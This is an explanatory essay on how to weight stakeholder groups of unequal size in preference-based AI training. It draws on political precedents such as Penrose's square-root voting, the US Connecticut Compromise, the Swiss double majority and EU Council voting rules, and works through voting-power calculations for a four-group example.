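# Square-root and degressively proportional weights as precedents for weighting stakeholder groups in AI training

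## The problem of weighting groups of unequal size

Developers shape much of the behavior of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training it on people's choices between its answers. These people belong to groups of very different sizes, such as countries, professions and religious communities. When the groups want different things, developers must decide how much weight to give each one. They can weight groups by headcount, so that a group with ten times the members gets ten times the say. They can also weight all groups equally or choose something in between.

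Federations and international bodies have argued over the same choice for much longer, and the schemes proposed or adopted for them are possible precedents for AI training. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed that countries in a world assembly should have votes proportional to the square root of their populations. The European Parliament gives large countries more seats than small ones, but fewer per inhabitant. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, passes most proposals only if enough member states support them and those states contain enough of the EU's population.

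In AI training, a stakeholder group is any set of people or organisations with a claim to influence how a model behaves. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps secondary-school pupils find a university course. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want it to feature them prominently.

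Real consultations also produce groups of unequal size. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to contested questions, and compared their rankings with its own written rules for model behaviour. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, so an average over all participants would give American preferences about a third of the weight, while an average over countries would give them one nineteenth. OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across participants, which made the choice between these averages less pressing, but it acknowledged that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

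A developer can avoid part of the problem by letting the model behave differently for different people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which half the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Any policy that treats all users alike, even one that picks between the answers at random, yields an average value of one half. A model that adapts its answer to the kind of user asking yields 1. Weights still matter for the behaviour that all users share, namely the defaults and the limits on how far any user may change them.

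### From preferences to a training objective

The standard way to train on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has two steps, which Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, summarise. The developer first fits a reward model, a program that assigns each answer a number, its reward, so that the rewards reproduce the choices people made. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

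probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give each answer an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point means people choose the answer with the higher reward about 73 per cent of the time. In the second step the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher reward on average.

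Neither step explicitly involves groups, but pooling everyone's comparisons still weights them. The reward model is trained on a weighted sum of the groups' preferences, and each group's weight is its share of the pool, which depends on who happened to supply the data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), by Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, describes this as influence that scales with frequency in the data set. Its simulation uses three groups of 20 raters each, so it is better evidence about the effects of fitting one reward to conflicting preferences than about the effects of being in a minority. When the raters are contractors who do not represent the public, the model follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences", in the words of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

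Pooling also destroys information. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers and a population split into two halves. One half gives the answers rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other gives them 0, ½ and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, every pair of answers ties, so a single reward model cannot identify the middle answer as the compromise. A developer who kept the halves separate could see that the middle answer leaves nobody with zero. But the plain average of the two halves' rewards is still ½ for every answer, so the middle one wins only under a rule that gives extra weight to whichever half is worse off.

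The alternative to pooling is to record which group each comparison came from. The developer then fits rewards for each group separately and works out a group score: the average reward that the group's members give to the model's output. The last step is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. For four groups, with S for a group's score and w for its weight:

training objective = w_A × S_A + w_B × S_B + w_C × S_C + w_D × S_D

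The weights add up to 1, and training changes the model in whatever direction raises the weighted total of the scores. Most of the technical work goes into estimating the scores, and the weights are set separately. Zhong and colleagues give every group the same weight, call this "a modeling and normative choice", and leave other weights for someone outside the method to specify. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study whose preferences to collect with a limited budget in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, and they let the purpose of the application set the weights. In one of their settings, the members of a chosen tenth of the population count double, which gives that tenth about 18 per cent of the total weight. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that population weighting and equal weighting "encode different normative priorities", and better estimates of the scores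 will not settle which to use.

The weights in the formula mean little unless the scores share a scale, because doubling every reward in group D has the same effect on the objective as doubling D's weight. Brodkey and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each person's valuations lie between 0 and 1. This is simple, but it also assumes that everyone has the same upper limit on how much they can care.

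The other is that a group with a given share of the weight does not necessarily get the same share of the answers. Kim and colleagues consider two answers and two groups, one with slightly more than half of the people. Plain RLHF, without the usual limit on how far training may move the model, always produces the larger group's answer. Small changes in weight can therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged or reverse it completely.

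### Four groups and three sets of weights

Suppose that the people with a stake in a model fall into four groups, A, B, C and D, with 64, 16, 16 and 4 per cent of the total. Nobody in this example belongs to two groups, although real groups usually overlap. The main weighting rules all raise each group's population to some power, then divide by the sum over all groups so that the weights add up to 100 per cent. An exponent of 1 gives proportional weights, 0 gives equal group weights, and 0.5 gives square-root weights. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) states the square-root formula in the same form. The square roots of 64, 16, 16 and 4 are 8, 4, 4 and 2, which add up to 18, so A gets 8/18 of the weight, or 44.4 per cent.

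| | Exponent 1 (proportional) | Exponent 0.5 (square root) | Exponent 0 (equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 44.4% | 25% |
| B | 16% | 22.2% | 25% |
| C | 16% | 22.2% | 25% |
| D | 4% | 11.1% | 25% |
| Weight of one member of D, relative to one member of A | 1 | 4 | 16 |

A outweighs the other three groups together by 64 to 36 under proportional weights, but they outweigh A by 55.6 to 44.4 under square-root weights and by 75 to 25 under equal weights. If A wants one answer and the other three want the opposite equally strongly, the exponent alone determines which answer the model learns to give. Giving small groups more weight also means that members of different groups no longer count the same, as the last row of the table shows.

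*CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), already uses an exponent between these values. The researchers asked people to rate criteria that a good answer should meet. When they score an answer, each criterion contributes its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, an exponent of 0.25. They wanted more raters to mean more weight, "with diminishing returns", and they acknowledge that other ways of combining the ratings would give other scores. Their weights apply to criteria, not to groups of people, but the same exponent would give the four groups weights of 34.3, 24.3, 24.3 and 17.2 per cent.

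Instead of using a power, a compromise can start with a base share, a fixed amount that every group receives regardless of its population. The US Electoral College, which elects the president, gives each state a base share of two electors, matching its two senators, plus one for each of its representatives, whose number roughly follows population. Square-root weights and base shares are both cases of degressive proportionality, in which larger groups get more in total but less per member.

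Some weights depend little on group size. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, names seven stakeholder groups, including regulators, industry and affected communities, and weights them partly by expertise and impact. Weights can also be chosen for accuracy. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) predicts how a population will answer survey questions by estimating each demographic group's answers and combining them. Equal weights gave the strongest results overall, probably because the estimates for groups that would otherwise have counted more tended to contain larger errors. Those errors are a good reason to distrust the estimates, but they have no bearing on how much say the groups deserve.

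### Votes, seats and chambers

Most of the theory of political weights concerns two-tier voting. People vote within their groups, and then one delegate from each group votes in a council, where delegates' votes have different weights. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) lists the EU's Council of Ministers, the US Electoral College, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, as the usual examples. Kirsch and Toth (2021) point out in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* that a legislature can avoid unequal weights within a country by drawing districts of roughly equal population and giving each one seat. Sovereign states would hardly agree to be divided this way, so their delegates represent populations of different sizes and need either unequal votes or a justification for equal ones.

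In the model Kirsch and Toth use, a delegate votes yes if a majority of the group is in favour, and no otherwise. This is a bloc vote, because the group's whole weight goes to one side however divided its members are. Suppose the four groups have proportional weights, 51 per cent of A's members favour a proposal, and everyone else opposes it. A's delegate casts all 64 votes in favour, and the proposal passes with the support of about 33 per cent of the people.

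Theorists use the term "democracy deficit" for the gap between the council's vote and a vote of the whole population. No set of weights eliminates this gap in every case, so theorists look for weights that keep it small on average. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) points out that averaging over possible votes requires a model of how people vote. Different models lead to different weights.

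A parliament distributes seats instead. A group with many seats sends many deputies, who can vote against one another, so the final count can show divisions within the group. Seats come in whole numbers, so each group's share has to be rounded, which affects a small group due a seat and a half much more than a large one.

In a two-chamber system, a proposal must pass one count by population and another by group, so there is no single weight to set. A double majority applies the same two tests within one body. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports a proposal to use one at the International Monetary Fund, where members' votes reflect their economic size. A decision would need a majority of the weighted votes and a majority of the member states. Among the four groups, B, C and D make up three of the four but have only 36 per cent of the people, so neither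 they nor A could pass a proposal that the other side opposed. The training objective has no direct counterpart to this, because it adds everything into one total and has no second test.

### What makes a political rule a useful precedent

Lawmakers and treaty negotiators designed these rules for groups of very different sizes, knowing which groups would gain. The weights in pooled training data, by contrast, may reflect only where raters were easiest to recruit.

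Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski calculated a precise quota, the share of the weighted votes that a proposal should need to pass, to go with square-root weights in the EU Council. In *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, Grimmett (2018) concludes that theory can inform the choice of quota, but that the choice remains a political one. Bachmann and colleagues similarly want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set the weights of stakeholder groups in AI development, so that developers cannot override the public on technical grounds. They expect that these weights may have to change from one stage of development to the next.

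Finally, anyone can check what a voting rule does. A standard measure is voting power, the probability that a voter or delegate changes the outcome under a stated model of how the others vote. It can differ sharply from the voter's assigned weight. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) credits Steven Brams and Paul Affuso with what was probably the first academic demonstration, in 1976, that Luxembourg had no voting power in the early Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. Luxembourg had one vote of seventeen. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a proposal from the European Commission needed twelve. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly eleven votes in favor, which was impossible because they each had an even number.

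## Counting people equally, counting groups equally, or requiring both

In the early Council of Ministers, Luxembourg had about 0.2 per cent of the six countries' people and nearly 6 per cent of the votes. Anyone who wants each person to count equally would object to that allocation, even if Luxembourg's vote could have affected the result. So would anyone who wants each country to count equally, because the larger countries had more votes. Several federations apply both principles by counting votes twice, once by person and once by member state, and pass a proposal only if it wins both counts.

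### One person, one vote

The argument for proportional weights is that a law binds everyone it covers, and they all have an equal claim to decide what it should be. A person's influence should therefore not depend on how many other people speak the same language or live in the same province. Equal group weights make it depend on that. In the four-group example, someone who moves from D to A loses nearly all of their influence even if their views stay the same.

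In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It always produces a result, even if the result is a tie. It is anonymous, meaning that two people can exchange ballots without changing the outcome. It is neutral, meaning that neither option has a built-in advantage. It is also responsive, meaning that if the vote is tied, one person changing sides breaks the tie. Equal group weights violate anonymity, because a ballot from D outweighs a ballot from A. But May's theorem is about counting people, so it supports weighting groups in proportion to their size only if each group's weight is split the way its members vote. If a delegate casts all of A's votes one way, the members of A who disagree add weight to the side they oppose.

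There is also an argument from welfare. De Mouzon, Laurent and Le Breton (2022), in *"One Man, One Vote" Part 2*, consider a council that divides a budget among territories, and they judge the result by the sum of everyone's benefits. Suppose that money benefits everyone in the same way and that each extra pound is worth a little less than the last. The sum is then largest when every person receives the same amount, so with M for the budget and n for a group's share of the people:

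best allocation to a group = n × M

The four groups would receive 64, 16, 16 and 4 from a budget of 100. If the council instead divides the money by seats, and every group has the same number of seats, each group gets 25, and a member of D receives sixteen times as much as a member of A. The argument assumes that the money buys private goods, which residents can divide among themselves. It does not apply to a school curriculum in a minority language, which costs about as much to write for ten thousand pupils as for a million.

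Germany's Federal Constitutional Court assessed the European Parliament against the principle of equal votes in 2009, when reviewing the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the EU's institutions. German politicians had complained that the treaty undermined their right to vote by taking power from the German parliament. The court based the right to an equal share in public authority on human dignity, which the German constitution puts beyond amendment. It noted that under the planned seat allocation, a member elected in Germany or France would represent about 857,000 people, one elected in Sweden 455,000, and one elected in Malta 67,000, so a Maltese vote could weigh about twelve times as much as a German one.

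The court worried most about close votes, in which a majority of the members might represent a minority of the citizens. A European government that depended on such a majority could rule against the wishes of most people. The court observed that federal states generally tolerate imbalances of this size only in a second chamber, alongside a first chamber that represents people equally. It also pointed out that weighting citizens' votes by nationality is inconsistent with the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality in almost everything else it does.

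The court still upheld the treaty, although it required Germany to strengthen its own parliament's role before ratifying. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, the judges were unanimous on the result and divided seven to one on the reasoning. The court held that unequal votes were lawful because one person, one vote "only applies within a people", and the European Parliament represents the peoples of the member states. But a parliament elected in this way could not claim to speak for a single European people, and so could not replace the national parliaments as the main source of democratic authority.

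This reasoning is nearly circular. Votes are allowed to be unequal because there is no European people, and the unequal votes are part of the evidence that the Parliament does not represent one. The court avoids the circularity by pointing out that sovereign states created the Union, gave it limited powers and can leave it. On that account, unequal votes are acceptable only if the groups were already political communities in their own right before they began making joint decisions.

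### One group, one vote

The case for equal group weights begins with communities rather than individuals. Under the United Nations Charter, all member states are sovereign equals, and India and Tuvalu each have one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's decisions are agreements among states. No state has authority over another, however many people it has, just as a large family has no right to run a smaller family's household.

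According to Madison's notes for *Friday, June 29*, William Samuel Johnson of Connecticut told the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution why its delegates could not agree. Some saw the states as districts of one political society, he said, while others saw them as separate societies, and the dispute would be endless as long as they argued from these different grounds. Johnson himself thought the states did exist as political societies and needed some power to defend themselves if they were to go on existing.

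Sovereignty is a better argument for unequal representation in a council where governments negotiate with one another than in the European Parliament. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas has used the equality of states to defend the Parliament's unequal seats. Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, reports the objection that its members work in political groups that cross borders, and that national interests play little part in their debates.

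Another argument for equal group weights doesn't depend on the groups being sovereign. Majority rule has to give people who lose a vote a reason to accept the result, and they have one if they might win the next vote. The German court made the same point in its Lisbon judgment when it recalled an earlier ruling that a majority in a democracy "can always change". But the majority may never change when opinion follows group lines. If A's members agree with one another on every question about language or religion, the 36 per cent of people in B, C and D lose every vote on those questions, and never affect the outcome even though each of them has an equal vote.

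Equal group weights end that domination but can create another. If B, C and D agree with one another against A, they win every time, and A's 64 per cent always lose. If each group votes as a bloc, an even smaller minority can win, because bare majorities within the three small groups, just over 18 per cent of all the people, are enough. Equal weights therefore protect against permanent defeat only when the small groups do not regularly side together against the large one.

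The third argument comes from the philosopher Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), which argues that people choose how to live from the options their language and culture give them. Members of a majority have this cultural background without effort, since schools, courts and public holidays already follow their customs. Members of a minority can lose it through a series of ordinary votes, even if nobody intends them harm. Kymlicka thinks this justifies protecting a minority from the larger society's decisions, but does not entitle the group to restrict its own members.

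It is a good argument for extra weight on questions that touch the group's language or way of life, and a much weaker one for extra weight on fishing quotas. Belgium's constitution makes a roughly similar distinction. Certain laws about the country's institutions and language communities need two thirds of all votes in each chamber, plus a majority of the Dutch-speaking members and a majority of the French-speaking members. Most other laws need an ordinary majority.

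### The Connecticut Compromise

The delegates of 1787 came from a confederation in which every state had one vote in Congress. The large states wanted representation by population in both chambers of a new legislature, and the small states wanted to keep their equal votes. On 11 June, Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed representation by population in the first chamber and an equal vote for each state in the second. His colleague Oliver Ellsworth defended the idea on 29 June by calling the country "partly national; partly federal", as quoted in the National Park Service's day-by-day account of the convention. Each group of states would be protected from the other by the chamber that used its preferred rule. The same day, the delegates rejected equal votes in the lower house by six states to four.

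James Wilson of Pennsylvania also opposed giving each state an equal vote in the Senate. Concordia University Irvine's *Saturday, June 30, 1787* recounts his speech, in which he said that equality would "enable the minority to control in all cases". By the population estimates the delegates were using, the seven smallest of the thirteen states had 24 ninetieths of the people, or about 27 per cent, and could outvote the other six. Wilson asked whether they were forming a government for men or for "the imaginary beings called States". Ellsworth replied that Wilson had misdescribed the plan. The states would have equal votes in only one of the two chambers, so the small states could protect themselves by blocking a measure but could not pass one on their own.

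The small states feared that Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania would combine against them. Madison objected that the three had little in common, since Virginia relied on tobacco, Massachusetts on fish and Pennsylvania on flour. He thought the real division lay between the states that depended on slavery and those that did not. If he was right, equal votes in the Senate did nothing to address that division and protected the small states from a danger that did not exist.

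The small states' bargaining position was stronger than their argument for equal votes. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large ones abandoned them, in what the National Park Service calls perhaps the harshest speech of the debates up to that point. Benjamin Franklin suggested an equal vote on everything except taxes and spending, where each state's vote would be proportional to the money it paid in, but the other delegates ignored him. The convention approved the compromise on 16 July by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. Concordia University Irvine's *Monday, July 16, 1787* notes that representatives of both sides had threatened to leave. Such threats explain why the large states gave way, but they do not show that equal votes were fair, and they have no force where the groups cannot leave.

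The population count was also flawed. To allocate seats in the House of Representatives, the delegates counted three fifths of the enslaved people in each state, who had no vote. The southern states thus gained seats for people whom their representatives did not represent.

*Federalist 62* (1788), an essay usually attributed to Madison, defended the result to the public. It described the equal vote as a recognition of the sovereignty the states had kept and a means of preserving it. It also counted the double test as an advantage, since every law would need the agreement of a majority of the people and then of a majority of the states. But Madison had not entirely given up his objection. The essay conceded that special protection for small states would make more sense if they shared interests distinct from those of the other states.

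### Switzerland, Germany and the EU Council

Swiss citizens vote directly on constitutional amendments. Since 1848, the year after the Catholic conservative cantons lost a short civil war, an amendment has needed a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons. A canton counts as in favour if most of its voters are. Six cantons count as half each, which makes a total of 23, so an amendment needs at least twelve. Zurich and Uri each count as one, although Zurich has about forty times as many inhabitants.

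The popular vote and the count of cantons usually agree, but not always. In 2013 an article on family policy failed because most cantons rejected it, although about 54 per cent of voters approved it. A 2020 proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad failed in the same way, with 50.7 per cent of voters in favour. In 2002 an initiative to restrict asylum won most of the cantons but failed because it lost the popular vote by a fraction of a per cent.

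Germany's second chamber, the Bundesrat, gives larger states more votes, but less than in proportion to their population. The constitution gives every state at least three votes. A state with more than two million inhabitants has four, one with more than six million has five, and one with more than seven million has six. Bremen, with roughly 700,000 people, therefore has half as many votes as North Rhine-Westphalia, with about 18 million, but about thirteen times as many per inhabitant. Each state must cast all its votes the same way. A bill that needs the Bundesrat's consent must win 35 of the 69 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Only some laws need consent, mainly those that affect the states' finances or administration. The Bundesrat can object to other laws, but the first chamber can override the objection.

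In the EU Council, both tests apply to a single vote of ministers. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) describes the rule in force since November 2014. A proposal needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal also requires at least four states, so three large countries cannot do it alone. Poland pressed unsuccessfully for square-root weights during the treaty negotiations.

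The Council's population test counts all the inhabitants of the states whose governments agree, whatever those inhabitants think, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted in its Lisbon judgment. A proposal can therefore pass the test without the support of most people. Suppose that the delegates of A, B and D support a proposal, that barely half of the people in each of these groups agree with them, and that everyone in C is opposed. By the Council's method, the proposal has the support of 84 per cent of the people, but only about 42 per cent actually support it. It would fail under the Swiss rule, because the first count is of ballots and a majority of them must be in favour.

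### The double majority among the four groups

The four groups' delegates can each vote yes or no, which makes 16 possible combinations. With proportional weights and a simple majority, a proposal passes in the eight combinations in which A votes yes, so A alone decides the outcome.

Under a double majority with both thresholds just above half, B, C and D cannot pass anything without A, and A needs at least two of them because two groups out of four are not a majority. The only winning combinations are A with B and C, A with B and D, A with C and D, and all four together.

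A delegate is pivotal in a winning combination if the proposal would fail without that delegate. A is pivotal in all four winning combinations. B is pivotal when it joins A and C or A and D, but not when everyone agrees, because the other three groups would still be enough to pass the proposal. C and D are also pivotal twice each. A therefore holds four of the ten pivotal positions, or 40 per cent, and each of the others holds two, or 20 per cent. If every delegate is equally likely to vote either way, A changes the outcome half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

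| | Proportional weights, simple majority | Equal group weights, simple majority | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning combinations, out of 16 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Share of voting power: A / B / C / D | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 |
| Smallest share of the people whose delegates can pass a proposal | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Smallest share of the people whose delegates can block one | 64% | 20% | 20% |

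D has as much power as B under the double majority, although B has four times as many members. Neither group's population ever changes whether the population test is passed, so each affects the outcome only by counting as one group.

These percentages depend on the measure. Petróczy and Csató use the Shapley–Shubik index, which assumes that delegates join a coalition in random order and measures how often each delegate's arrival gives it enough support to win. A's arrival does this whenever A joins third or fourth, so A scores 50 per cent and the others just under 17 per cent each. Petróczy and Csató prefer this index for the Council because it suits members whose opinions tend to move together, whereas counting pivotal positions suits members who decide independently.

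The thresholds also matter. The Council's thresholds of 55 and 65 per cent would produce the same four winning combinations. But if the population threshold were raised to 85 per cent, A could no longer win with D and only one of the other two, because those three groups have 84 per cent of the people. A, B and C would all have to agree, and they could then win without D, so a rule that seems to protect small groups would leave the smallest one with no power.

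Petróczy and Csató studied this kind of effect in the real Council by recalculating every country's power for population thresholds from 51 to 80 per cent and for 11 to 20 required states. Under the current rule, Germany has 18.6 per cent of the people and 17.9 per cent of the power, while Malta has 0.12 per cent of the people and 0.83 per cent of the power. Twenty of the 27 states have more power than their share of the population, but only a quarter of the EU's people live in them. Combining a high population threshold with a low number of required states made power more unequal than population, which defeats the purpose of having a second test.

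They also calculated that 13.2 per cent of possible coalitions can pass a proposal at present. A Franco-German working group proposed in 2023 to set both thresholds at 60 per cent. This would lower the population threshold by five points, but it would also raise the number of states required from 15 to 17, shift power to small countries and cut the share of winning coalitions to 8.4 per cent. Thresholds of 61 per cent of the people and 14 states would increase that share to 20.8 per cent, and no country would lose more than about 2 per cent of its present power. These figures treat all coalitions as equally likely, which is not true of any real council, so they are useful for comparing rules but a poor guide to how many proposals will pass.

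### Who gains from extra votes

If extra votes in Congress benefit small states, the easiest benefit to measure is money. Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, examined four US relief laws that sent around $900 billion to state and local governments during the Covid-19 pandemic. One more senator or representative per million residents predicted an extra $670 of aid per resident. Montana, for instance, had three members of Congress for about a million people, and Arkansas had six for about three million, a difference of one per million. Accounting for lost tax revenue, unemployment and the size of each state's public sector hardly changed the gap. Most of the gap came through general relief, where the formulas guaranteed every state a minimum amount, which was in effect a base share paid in dollars.

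Evidence from the whole federal budget is less clear. Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa (2013), in *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?*, describe earlier work that put Wyoming's advantage over California at $1,148 per person in 1990, about a third of federal spending in Wyoming. They doubt that the Senate can explain a gap that large. The usual measure of over-representation is senators per resident, which is two divided by the population, so it also reflects any other reason that federal spending per person is higher in small states. Studies that follow each state over time have a further problem, because population growth lowers a state's senators per resident and, if budgets are slow to adjust, its spending per resident too.

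Larcinese and colleagues used spending data from 1978 to 2002 to separate the effect of a state being small from the effect of it growing slowly. Once they did, the advantage of small states shrank substantially, and they found some evidence of it only in defence spending. Fast-growing states lost money whether they were large or small.

The best test of whether extra representation brings extra money would change a place's representation without changing its population. American courts came close to running one in the 1960s, when they ordered states to redraw their legislative districts with equal populations. De Mouzon and colleagues cite Stephen Ansolabehere and James Snyder's calculation that this moved about $7 billion a year from formerly over-represented counties to formerly under-represented ones. So extra representation does bring extra money, at least in state legislatures. How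 much extra money the Senate brings small states is still uncertain, but the effect seems most likely where Congress writes the formula itself. Lee's *Representation and Public Policy* (1998) supports this, finding that over-represented states received more per resident from domestic programmes, particularly those with formulas set by Congress.

Small states also want to avoid losing all the time. In *A year of Council votes*, von Ondarza (2026) counted how often each EU government failed to support a measure that passed in the Council's 97 public votes between July 2025 and July 2026. Hungary did so 14 times, Austria 12 and Germany seven. Austria's 12 were all abstentions, which von Ondarza attributes to disputes within its governing coalition. Spain voted no five times. Four small states, Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania and Luxembourg, were never on the losing side.

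Size does not predict who loses in these votes, much as Madison argued about the American states. But ministers usually vote only after negotiating a wide agreement, and none of the 97 votes ended in a rejection. The record therefore leaves out proposals that governments dropped because they could not win, and concessions that small states obtained beforehand. The council also requires a double majority. Small states might do well there because their interests are ordinary or because the large states need their votes, and counting lost votes cannot separate the two explanations.

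### Deadlock and the advantage of the status quo

A double majority violates neutrality, May's condition that neither option should start with an advantage, because supporters of a change have to win both counts and opponents only one. If A and B want a new rule and C and D prefer the old one, the old one survives, although A and B contain 80 per cent of the people. If each group votes as a bloc, bare majorities in C and D are enough to keep the old rule, and together they make up little more than 10 per cent of all the people.

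In defending the US Senate, *Federalist 62* admits that the "complicated check on legislation" may sometimes do harm as well as good. It argues that governments of the American kind suffer more from passing too many laws, too easily, than from passing too few. It adds that the large states could always resist unreasonable demands through their control of taxation and spending in the House. The first argument is incomplete, because the same check that stops a bad law from passing also stops a later majority from repealing one. The check therefore helps only if the laws already in force are better than the ones it prevents. A model in training may have no earlier rule to fall back on.

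Defenders of the EU's double majority compare it with unanimity, which most Council decisions on foreign policy still require. Among the four groups, unanimity would leave one winning combination out of 16, while the double majority leaves four. In September 2026, eleven member states called for limits on national vetoes. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes their letter, which warned that the Union would otherwise "have legitimacy but no strength". The signatories included six of the nine largest members but only one of the nine smallest, Luxembourg.

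Müller (2026), in *Expanding EU majority voting is in the interest of small member states*, thinks the small states that held back have misjudged their interests. A large state that dislikes a common policy can refuse to take part, and the policy often collapses without it. When a small state uses its veto, the others can go ahead without it, outside the EU's procedures. Under a double majority, the large states cannot pass anything without a good number of small ones, and the small ones can sometimes help to outvote a large one. Müller notes that in the 1965–66 crisis France insisted on keeping national vetoes, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted more majority voting. His argument is convincing for a small state that usually wants the EU to act, but a small state with one vital interest that most of the others oppose is still safer with a veto.

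Constitution-makers have also limited the drawback of requiring both majorities by requiring them only for certain decisions. In Switzerland, a popular vote on an ordinary federal law needs only a majority of the voters, while constitutional amendments and a few other decisions of similar weight also need a majority of the cantons.

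## Square-root weights and equal influence for every voter

When delegates cast bloc votes, proportional weights give A all the power and the members of B, C and D none. Lionel Penrose devised square-root weights to give every person the same influence in the General Assembly of the new United Nations.

### How likely one vote is to matter

Penrose measured influence by voting power. In two-tier voting, a person changes the outcome only if their vote decides which way the delegate votes, and the delegate's vote decides the outcome in the council. If the groups vote independently of one another, the two chances multiply:

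influence of one person = chance of deciding the group's vote × chance that the delegate decides the outcome

To find the chance of deciding the group's vote, Penrose assumed that everyone votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin. In a group of N people, where N is odd, one person's vote decides the result only if the other N − 1 people split evenly. With three people, the other two disagree in two of the four possible cases, so the chance is one half. With five people, the other four can vote in 16 ways, six of which are ties, so the chance is three eighths. In general:

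chance of deciding the group's vote = (number of ways in which exactly half of the others vote yes) / 2^(N − 1)

For large groups, a standard approximation turns this into a simpler formula:

chance of deciding the group's vote ≈ √(2 / (πN))

Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, also calculates the chance for an even N, where a tie counts as a rejection, and gets nearly the same result.

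A voter's chance of casting the deciding vote falls more slowly than the group grows. If N people vote by tossing coins, the number of yes votes usually lands within about √N of half, so an exact tie is one of roughly √N likely results. Making the group four times as large therefore halves each member's chance.

Suppose the four groups have 100 million people between them. A member of A then has about one chance in 10,000 of deciding A's vote, a member of B or C has one in 5,000, and a member of D has one in 2,500. For every member to have equal influence, A's delegate must be four times as likely as D's to decide the outcome in the council, and twice as likely as B's or C's. Those are the ratios between the square roots 8, 4, 4 and 2. A member of A would have four times the influence of a member of D if the delegates' power were proportional to population, and a quarter of it if all delegates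 had equal power.

### Weights from the expected margin

Penrose's paper also contains another route to the square root. When A's delegate votes yes, some of A's 64 million people disagree, and each of them cancels out one supporter. What remains is the margin, the number of people on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. If everyone tosses a coin, its average size is:

average margin ≈ √(2N / π)

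This comes to about 6,400 people in A, 3,200 in each of B and C, and 1,600 in D. A's delegate speaks for four times as many people as D's, although A has sixteen times as many members.

Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, explains why the average margin makes a good weight. Kirsch looks for the weights that minimise the democracy deficit, measured as the average squared difference between the council's vote and a popular vote. For one group, let S be its yes votes minus its no votes, and let w be its delegate's weight. The delegate adds w to the council's total when S is positive and subtracts w when S is negative. The average squared error is then:

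average of S² − 2w × (average margin) + w²

This is smallest when w equals the average margin. Because the groups vote independently, Kirsch can choose the best weight for each one separately. This step doesn't require members of the same group to vote independently of one another. Whether they do affects only the margin, which grows faster than the square root of the group's size if members tend to agree.

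*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* illustrates the advantage of square-root weights with an imaginary union of seven states. One has 49 million people, three have 16 million each and three have one million each. A bare majority in the largest state and two thirds of the people in the smallest states support a proposal, but three quarters of the people in the middle-sized states oppose it. Only 39 per cent of the population is in favour. The proposal still passes under a double-majority rule, because four of the seven delegates vote yes and their states contain 52 per cent of the people. With square-root weights it gets 10 votes out of 22 and fails.

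That example is hand-picked, and square-root weights can fail in the same way. Among the four groups, bare majorities in A and D would outvote a unanimous B and C by 10 votes to 8, with the support of only about 34 per cent of all the people. In theory, if voters are independent and the council decides by simple majority, square-root weights minimise the average number of people whose side loses in the council despite having more supporters.

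According to Grimmett, Penrose proved the formula for deciding a vote, stated the one for the margin, and did not note how they were related. Multiplying the chance of deciding a vote by N gives the average margin:

N × √(2 / (πN)) = √(2N / π)

Grimmett explains this with conditional influence, which is how much more likely a proposal is to pass when a particular member votes yes than when they vote no. If a group is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, its members' conditional influences add up to the average margin, whether or not they vote independently. Conditional influence equals the chance of deciding the vote when voters are independent, but the two can be very different when they aren't. In a large group whose members always agree, no single person can change the result, even though knowing one vote is enough to know the result. The margin still yields a weight for such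 a group, which is why Grimmett considers conditional influence the better basis for Penrose's weights.

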